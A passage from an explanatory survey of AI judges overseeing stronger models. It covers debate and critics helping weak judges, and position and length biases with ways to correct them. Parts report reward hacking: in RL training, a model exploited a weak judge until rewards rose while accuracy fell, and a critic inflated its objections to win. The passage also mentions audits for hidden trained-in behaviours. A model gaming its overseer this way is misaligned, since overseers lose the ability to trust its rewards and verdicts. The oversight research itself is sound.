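| Accuracy on strong answers: gain from training on strong answers instead of weak ones | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 |
| Accuracy on weak answers: change from training on strong answers instead of weak ones | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 |

The first row alone could mean that a strong model's mistakes are just harder to spot. The second row shows that outdated training contributed too, because judges trained on the newer answers did better on them. Those judges also lost little on the older answers, so a developer can usually replace an old judge with a new one, even for checking old models.

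Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers gave a better balance of performance on older and newer answers than training on either alone. Every judge model also did worse on problems that were not in its training data, even when the answers came from familiar models. A developer who updates a judge therefore needs new questions as well as new answers.

These losses are modest, but the experiment covers a single step between models released from June 2024 to March 2025. A judge used across several generations may lose more. Ageing also affects the correction methods described earlier, which assume that a judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

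### Consultancy and debate

Instead of retraining a weak judge, a developer can give it arguments from stronger models. Researchers compare three arrangements:

- In direct judging, the judge decides without help.
- In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer, and in some versions the judge can question it.
- In debate, two strong models argue before the judge, usually on opposite sides.

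Irving and colleagues proposed debate between models in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. If one model argues that the paracetamol limit is ten tablets, its opponent can quote the line of the leaflet that gives eight, and the judge then has only that line to check. The judge remains tool-free because the arguments only add text for it to read.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of two-answer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy throughout. The researchers acknowledge that consultancy was easy to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

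Debate reliably beat direct judging only on questions about an article that the debaters could quote and the judge could not see. Even on those questions, debate did not help Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and every judge did best when it read the article itself. A developer who has the source should therefore put it in the packet before considering debate.

On text questions where everyone had the same information, including questions in mathematics, logic and science, the effect of debate depended on the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself. More rounds of argument had no significant effect. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict either made no difference or reduced its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models' training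 included far more ordinary questions than debates.

They also examined cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone consultant convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. That trade may be worthwhile for a check meant mainly to catch faults.

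### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. In their version, a strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of that model, the critic, states whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then labels the answer correct or incorrect. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

The table shows how macro-F1 changes when a critic joins. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last column shows how often the judges did some checking of their own in a reviewed set of correct verdicts, first under consultancy and then under debate.

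| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with a critic | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
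| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The changes in the bottom two rows could be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better or only barely better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking of their own once they had the critic's statement. In the other three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges kept checking. Gemini 3 Flash improved a lot with its critic, although it could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself. This supports the idea that a judge can check work it could not have produced.

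Most of the benefit came from rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rejections of correct answers hardly changed.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example from a programming task in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only when *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the task and approved the program. When there was a critic, it gave the correct minimum and a failing case. The judge then worked through *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, calculated that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

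In a second task, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0, but the program had no such rule and printed a wrong result for that input. The judge still dismissed the objection with high confidence, so including a correct criticism in the packet does not help if the judge does not test it.

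The critic's opening statement was enough. In the successful pairings, removing the later rounds of argument left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. On code, using a second consultant instead of a critic worked less well than debate, so the benefit came from the criticism and not from the extra text or computation. A developer who wants this kind of help can add one critique from a strong model to the packet.

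This recipe has some problems. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models, and with only five pairings it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from the judge's general ability. A more serious problem is that judges in the successful pairings ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so a developer who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly. Keeping the weaker judge makes sense mainly when there is reason not to trust a stronger model's verdict on its own.

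### Debate during training

A weak judge has a harder job when its verdicts train the model it checks, because that model learns to do whatever the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge solved about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

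When the judge worked alone, the rewards it gave kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell, and its verdicts matched the correct labels less and less often. Adding a critic to training kept the judge accurate for much longer. With the critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. The two-point gain is small, but the model also kept its accuracy as training continued, which matters because developers without correct labels cannot tell when to stop.

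An even weaker judge failed sooner, but another round of argument made up for this. Later rounds may therefore help in training, even though they hardly changed the verdicts of Elasky and colleagues' judges. The researchers also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate.

### People and models as judges of debates

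People are also weaker than the models they check in some subjects. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

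The five experiments involved 507 people. The first row of the table comes from the experiment where each person judged one debate alone, and its percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct choices out of 92. The other rows show models judging without any instruction about what to believe. The *p* value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

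| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Consultancy did not help the people who tried it, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. It significantly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

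The study's title suggests a sharper contrast than its table shows. People improved the most, but they started below chance, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. After the debate, they were still far less accurate than most of the models had been before it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the models probably had this information already, so a debate added little and could lead them to abandon a correct answer.

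The researchers also gave some models a false belief in their instructions, to see whether debate would correct it. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had also told these judges to answer from their assigned point of view, so the low scores may partly reflect compliance with that instruction.

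Gemma 3 4B fell to about chance level. Gemma 7B in the 2024 experiments and Qwen3-4B in Elasky and colleagues' experiments did not benefit from debate either. The smallest judges have the most to gain from good arguments but seem least able to recognize them. The comparison with people is also limited, because the authors wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them, and the gap in ability between Claude Opus 4.5 and the commercial judges was fairly small.

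### Weak critics and specialist judges

The weak model can instead act as the critic and leave the decision to the strong model. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) presents a method in which the weak model only has to suggest a direction for revision that does not mislead the strong model. It does not solve the task or give a verdict. In the paracetamol example, a weak critic might write "check the limit for this age group" without knowing the limit.

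The researchers found that a weak model's critiques could improve a strong model's answers without further training, and that the gain depended on their quality. They then selected good critiques and trained the strong model to behave as if it had received them. Writing a critique is much less demanding for the weak model than giving a verdict. It also provides less protection, because the strong model can ignore a correct objection and nobody else rejects the answer.

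An independent experiment in June 2026 gave a small specialist judge to a stronger model conducting an investigation. It used AuditBench, a test built by Anthropic researchers in which an investigator agent has to discover a hidden behaviour trained into a model. The experimenter trained Gemma 2 2B to score single replies for signs of such behaviour. On new examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with those of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had supplied the training labels.

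In a small first comparison, the agent's success rate rose from 48% to 60% when it was instructed to use the judge early. The overall gain disappeared in a larger sample with 25 audits per behaviour. The judge clearly helped with one behaviour from its training that the agent usually missed. It worsened results for another behaviour from its training that the agent already found without help, apparently by drawing the agent away from a correct line of inquiry.

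The agent mostly used the judge to confirm ideas it already had. When it could choose what to score, 98% of its requests concerned a reply it had just obtained to test its own hypothesis. The judge accounted for at most about 0.02% of an audit's cost, and the agent for at least 97%, so a cheap judge could save money only by shortening the agent's work. The instructions to use the judge early instead raised the cost of an audit by about 17%.

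## Preference for an answer's position

Irrelevant features of a prompt can change a judge's verdict even when the model has enough knowledge for the task. The order of the answers is the easiest of these features to test, because a tester can simply swap them and run the judge again. Suppose one assistant gives the paracetamol limit as eight tablets and another gives it as ten. A pairwise judge picks "eight" when that answer comes first, but picks "ten" after the swap. The judge may favour whichever answer comes first, which is position bias, or it may pick more or less at random, in which case its verdict could also change when the same prompt is repeated. To tell these apart, a tester has to repeat the prompt unchanged as well as swap the answers.

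Wang, Li and colleagues drew early attention to position preference in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), and Zheng and colleagues also measured it that year. Wang's group found that swapping the order of the answers produced fewer conflicting verdicts when the two answers' scores were further apart.

### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, use three measures to separate bias from chance. Repetition stability is the average share of runs that give the most common verdict when the judge sees an identical prompt several times:

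RS = (1/*N*) Σ *m*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *n*ⱼ is the number of runs of prompt *j*, and *m*ⱼ is how many of those runs gave the most common verdict.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders:

PC = (pairs with the same verdict in both orders)/*n*

Preference fairness describes the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. Let *p* be the number of pairs on which the judge leaned towards the first slot, and *r* the number on which it leaned towards the second. A pair also counts as leaning if the judge picks a slot in one order and declares a tie in the other. The raw score weights each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

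*F* = *r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*)

PF = 2(*F* − *F*min)/(*F*max − *F*min) − 1

The second line rescales *F* so that −1 means the judge always chose the first slot, +1 means it always chose the second, and 0 means no net preference.

The table shows ten invented pairs of answers, X and Y. The judge evaluates each pair three times with X first and once with Y first.

| Pairs | Choices with X first | Choice with Y first | Result |
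|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | X, X, X | X | Consistent |
| 5–6 | Y, Y, Y | Y | Consistent |
| 7–9 | X, X, X | Y | First slot both times |
| 10 | Y, Y, X | X | Second slot both times, by majority |

Nine prompts have a stability of 1 and the tenth has 2/3, so RS is 0.97. Six of the ten pairs are consistent, so PC is 0.6. With *p* = 3 and *r* = 1, *F* = 1 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −2. *F* can range from −10 to 10, so PF is −0.2, a mild preference for the first slot.

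For pairs, the formula for *F* simplifies to *r* − *p*, so PF is (*r* − *p*)/*n*, and opposite errors cancel. If the judge had favored the first slot in two of the four inconsistent pairs and the second slot in the other two, PF would be 0, although order would still have decided four of the ten verdicts.

A judge that chose between two answers by coin toss would have an average repetition stability (RS) of 0.75 over three runs, not 0.5, because at least two of the three runs always agree. With three runs and two options, a second run of the same prompt contradicts the first at a rate of 2(1 − RS). An RS of 0.96 therefore means that 8% of verdicts would change on a second run, even with the answers in the same order.

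### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues applied the measures to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The answers came from about 40 models and covered 22 tasks, eight from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a software development benchmark. The judges compared each answer with a fixed baseline answer to the same question, in both orders, and the study produced over 150,000 judgments. To measure stability, the researchers ran a sample of the prompts three times each, at a setting that allows random variation.

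| Judge | MT-Bench: RS | PC | PF | DevBench: RS | PC | PF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

GPT-4o gives the clearest evidence that the bias is systematic. On MT-Bench it almost never changed its verdict when given the same prompt again, but it changed 24% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Claude 3 Haiku changed 77% of its verdicts on DevBench, nearly always choosing whichever answer came second. Chance may explain more of the changes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MT-Bench. Swapping the answers changed 18% of its verdicts, and its stability score suggests that repeating the same prompt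 could have changed up to 8% of verdicts.

The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no net preference on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench. A developer therefore cannot assume that a judge with little bias on one kind of question will have little on another. Judges can also become less consistent when they compare more answers. When GPT-3.5-Turbo chose among three answers instead of two, its consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.70 to 0.34, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.76 to 0.68.

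Shi and colleagues also found that the quality gap between the answers strongly predicts the bias. Judges were much more consistent when one answer was clearly better. The length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt had very little effect.

However, their measure of the gap exaggerates this relationship. They calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance between a model's win rate against the baseline and 50%, and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge contradicts itself on 60% of pairs, those pairs add 30 points to the win rate, which must then lie between 30% and 70%. Low consistency therefore makes the measured gap small, however unequal the answers are. The relationship is still plausible, and Wang and colleagues' earlier result, based on scores, supports it.

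### Why recent measurements differ

Recent estimates of position bias differ widely. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its short title with another paper, found an effect of at most 0.04 in five judges, measured as the rate of choosing the first slot minus the rate of choosing the second. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz report that four models comparing dictionary definitions chose the first one 65.7% of the time, which would be 0.31 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties.

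A simple model shows how the quality gap could produce such differences. *DIAL* (2026) describes how the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard model of paired comparisons, can include the order of the answers. In its simplest form:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = *g* + *d*

Here *g* is the quality advantage of the first answer, which is negative if the second is better, and *d* is the judge's bias towards the first slot. If *d* is 0.65, the judge chooses the first of two equally good answers 65.7% of the time. Suppose instead that one answer would win 88% of the time if order had no effect, and that it comes first in half the prompts. With the same bias, the judge chooses the first slot only 57% of the time. If the better answer would win 98% of the time without the bias, the judge chooses the first slot 51% of the time. A benchmark full of easy pairs can therefore make a biased judge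 look almost neutral.

This does not explain Soumik's result, because his pairs were identical answers with no quality gap, where the model predicts the largest effect. A more likely explanation is that the judges could declare a tie and could easily see that the two answers were the same. Two slightly different texts are a harder test. Lech Mazur (2026) had models compare lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. On average they picked the first version shown 63% of the time, and the median model reversed its choice on 45% of the pairs for which it named a winner. GPT-5.4 did so on 66%. Given these results, Soumik's suggestion that better training has made position bias negligible is hard to accept as a general claim.

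A judge that picks the first answer more than half the time may be unbiased, since the better answers may happen to come first. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of answers in seven languages, human annotators preferred the answer labelled A in 58–64% of their decisive judgments on four of five criteria. A model that agreed with them perfectly would also appear to favour A. The researchers avoided this problem by showing twelve judges every pair in both orders.

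| Judge | Net preference for the first slot | Verdicts unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2% |
| Average of all twelve | +0.14 | 64.8% |

Qwen3-32B had almost no net preference but changed nearly a third of its verdicts. Reporting only the first column would make it look as reliable as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of the changes may be random. The average preference for the first slot was higher when the judges assessed relevance (0.20) than when they assessed naturalness (0.06).

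Judges can also favor opposite positions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of news summaries where order biased Claude Haiku 4.5. When shown each pair in both orders, the judge chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs and whichever came first both times for one. In 27 runs that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines, models chose the first of two texts between 11% and 92% of the time. Even the same judge can vary between runs. GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

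The quality gap probably explains why a judge is more consistent on some pairs of answers than on others. It explains much less of the difference between studies, which also used different judges, tie rules and measures.

### Judging both orders

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in which one answer is better. It identifies the better answer in 60 pairs and picks whichever answer comes first in the other 40.

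| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Tie | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order, better answer always first | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One order, better answer always second | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| One order, chosen at random (on average) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 60 | 0 | 40 | 200 |

With a fixed order, the judge's apparent accuracy depends on where the better answers are placed. Judging each pair in both orders removes this dependence, because each answer in the 40 difficult pairs wins once. Averaging the two verdicts gives each of those answers half a win, so the better answers score 80 wins out of 100 overall. A random order gives the same score on average, but any single score varies by chance. Counting disagreements between the two verdicts as ties gives the same totals and also identifies the 40 pairs in which the judge could not tell which answer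 was better.

Neither method helps the judge find the better answer in those 40 pairs. The second call contains the same evidence as the first, so a judge that could not tell whether the right limit was eight tablets or ten still cannot. Even a verdict that is the same in both orders can be wrong.

In Soumik's tests, calling disagreements ties raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, where people's own verdicts include ties, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A tie is always wrong on such pairs, so the method discarded correct verdicts. For a minimal check, this loss may be acceptable if a person reviews the ties, since the ties then work like the "unknown" option.

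A better prompt can improve a judge in ways that a second call cannot. When Soumik also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step and score five criteria, its ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5% of pairs, and its agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. But with the same combination, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement on LLMBar fell to 53.5%, from 66.5% with a plain prompt and a single order. Removing order effects entirely would still leave other errors. In machine translation research, *FiRE* (2026) found that sensitivity to order did not fully explain judges' lower agreement with people on hard cases.

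Judging both orders doubles the number of calls. Shi and colleagues' version for longer lists puts each answer in each position once, which takes five calls for five answers. Someone who only wants to rank models can save money by randomising the order across many questions and judging each pair once, because the preference for a position averages out. Randomising doesn't suit a check on individual outputs, where each verdict matters by itself. A developer could also fit the model with the push *d* to verdicts from mixed orders and subtract the estimated push, but *d* may differ between tasks.

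### Pointwise judging and the order of the rubric

A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so it can't favor an answer for appearing before another. However, the prompt may still list the possible scores, from "Score 1: the answer is wrong" to "Score 5: the answer is fully correct", for example. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat choosing a score as answering a multiple-choice question and test whether the order of the options matters.

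In one experiment, six open models judged the same answers with the five score descriptions in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored order would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even.

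Position bias also affects simple correct-or-incorrect checks. Five of the six judges showed more bias with two options than with five. Gemma 3 27B's average bias with two options was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time. A nine-point scale also tended to increase the bias, while scales of three or five points generally produced less.

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

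These shifts can change which answer wins. Averaging scores over ten orders of the options, instead of using the standard order, changed the top-ranked of four answers on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because a single order usually gives whole-number scores, which tie more often than averages. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias, still changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

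Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, while repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8%. A developer with money for three calls per answer should therefore shuffle the options each time.

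## Preference for length and style

A tester can swap two answers without altering either of them, but can't lengthen an answer without changing its content. This makes a preference for length harder to measure than a preference for position. A longer answer may also deserve to win because it tells the user more. Take a correct answer of 13 words, "An adult may take up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours", and two ways of adding 17 more:

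- **More information:** "One or two extra are unlikely to do harm, but too much paracetamol can damage the liver."
- **More words:** "In other words, eight is the maximum number of tablets for an adult within any single day."

A judge is responding to length if it prefers both longer versions to the original by the same margin, and to content if it prefers only the version with the liver warning. These two kinds of judge could look equally biased toward length on a benchmark where the better answers also tend to be longer.

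### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer *z* to a question *x* has two parts:

*Q*(*z*|*x*) ∝ *D*(*z*|*x*) + *H*(*z*|*x*)

*D* is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and does not depend on length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the question. The liver warning raises *H*, while repeating the limit hardly changes it and may lower *D*. On this account, judges favor long answers because these usually contain more information, not because of the length itself.

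The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the baseline answers and the test answers, the latter under various special instructions, and judged the results. With no special instruction, the test answers would win 50% of the time.

One experiment varied desirability and kept the amount of information as constant as possible. Pasting the same answer three times brought the win rate below 50%, although it tripled the length. Answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to be biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail did much worse than the baseline, and answers it wrote to be logical did better. Another experiment varied only the amount of information, and detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

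The pasted answers are good evidence against a simple preference for length, but three copies of one text are a much more obvious fault than ordinary padding. The experiments also show that both parts matter, but not that they add up as in the formula.

A more practical problem is that Hu and colleagues define both parts, desirability and information, relative to the judge. If a judge doesn't know the paracetamol limit, and the ten-tablet answer includes invented details about how the body absorbs each dose, then for this judge the answer is no less desirable and the invented details count as information. A preference for information can therefore lead to wrong verdicts, as a preference for length can.

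*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found a preference for more informative answers in judges that compare answers about images. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. They measured length bias separately, as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right. For example, a judge with 90% accuracy when the longer answer is right and 70% when the shorter one is right has a length bias of 20 points.

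### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Developers could raise a model's AlpacaEval score just by asking it for longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction that estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. Because the baseline is always the same, its parameters can be folded into the model's, which gives:

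*P*(model wins) = logistic[ *θ* + *φ* · tanh(Δ/*σ*) + *ψγ*ₓ ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The three terms inside the brackets stand for the model, the length and the instruction:

- *θ* is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. *φ* is the strength of the length effect for this model.
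- *γ*ₓ is the difficulty of instruction *x*, and *ψ* is how much that difficulty affects the model compared with the baseline.

If the two answers are equally long, Δ is 0 and the length term disappears. The adjusted win rate is the average of what remains over all instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average of logistic( *θ* + *ψγ*ₓ )

Suppose *θ* is −0.4, *φ* is 1, and the instruction term is 0. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the model wins with probability logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40%. According to the regression, the model leads only because its answers are longer.

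The researchers tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Concise: raw | Adjusted | Standard: raw | Adjusted | Detailed: raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
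| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. Claude 2.1's score still moved by 12 points, compared with 15 before. Some of that movement may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that has to be brief may leave out something useful. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain of that size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

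The length adjustment also created a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute their losses to their length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of *φ*, which reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

The method assumes that the whole effect of length is unwanted. The regression uses only an answer's length, so it treats the liver warning and the repeated limit alike. When a model nearly always writes longer answers than the baseline, there are few answers of equal length, which makes the result depend on the shape of the curve as well. The method adjusts a model's average without identifying which wins came from length, so it cannot correct the verdict on a single answer.

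### Comparing answers of equal length

Hu and colleagues proposed matching lengths before judging. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers for each instruction, one in each length range from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares the model's answer with the reference answer in the same range. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's answers won under three prompts, as judged by people and by GPT-4 Turbo itself. The "Quality Enhancement" prompt asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

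| Instruction | People, usual reference | GPT-4, usual reference | GPT-4, adjusted by regression | People, matched length | GPT-4, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points when people judged and by 50 when GPT-4 did, so in this experiment GPT-4 favored detail no more than people did. People may share GPT-4's bias, or detailed answers may be better.

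The regression estimates preferences at equal length, so it should be compared with people's verdicts on answers of matched length. It differs from those verdicts by about 2 to 10 points. GPT-4's direct verdicts on the same pairs are closer, within about one point. Hu and colleagues argue that the regression misrepresents human preferences because its figures differ from people's by 7 to 24 points, but they compare it with the first column, where people judged answers of unequal length.

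Matching lengths requires someone to produce extra references, and an answer may get worse when a model lengthens or shortens it to fit a word count. The researchers also used GPT-4 as the only judge in this comparison.

Longer answers can also inflate the apparent benefit of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lengthened the answers of TÜLU 2 models by about 40%. It also raised their win rates, and most of that improvement remained at matched length. The largest model gained 8.3 points on the usual benchmark and 7.0 at matched length, while the smallest gained 4.7 and 3.2.

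### Length preference in newer judges

Soumik tested a plain prompt and eight remedies on five judges. The remedies included rubrics, step-by-step reasoning, swapping the order of the answers, votes among several runs or models, and combinations of these. An April 2026 preprint reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers, but the later version, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reports that three prefer longer ones. In the table, a positive score means the judge chose the longer answer, or the one with markdown formatting, more often than the alternative. A score of 1 would mean it always did.

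| Judge, plain prompt | Length, April | Length, later | Markdown, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

The difference comes mainly from how Soumik scored the verdicts. He had a model expand 50 short answers, but 16 of the expansions were shorter than the originals. In April, he seems to have counted a vote for the original in these pairs as a vote for brevity, although the original was the longer text. In the later version, he uses word counts to determine which answer is longer.

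Correcting one such vote moves the score by 2/50, so correcting all 16 moves it by 0.64. The scores of Claude, Gemini Pro and Llama rose by exactly that amount, which suggests that these judges chose the longer answer in all 16 pairs. If the other verdicts stayed the same, Gemini Pro's +0.40 comes from those 16 votes plus a net 4 votes for the longer answer in the 34 pairs where the expansion had worked. On the same assumption, Claude favored the shorter answer by a net 22 votes in those 34 pairs. A failed expansion may have faults besides being short, so the evidence that these judges favor padding is weaker than the later scores suggest.

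Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs, so they can recognise a fuller answer.

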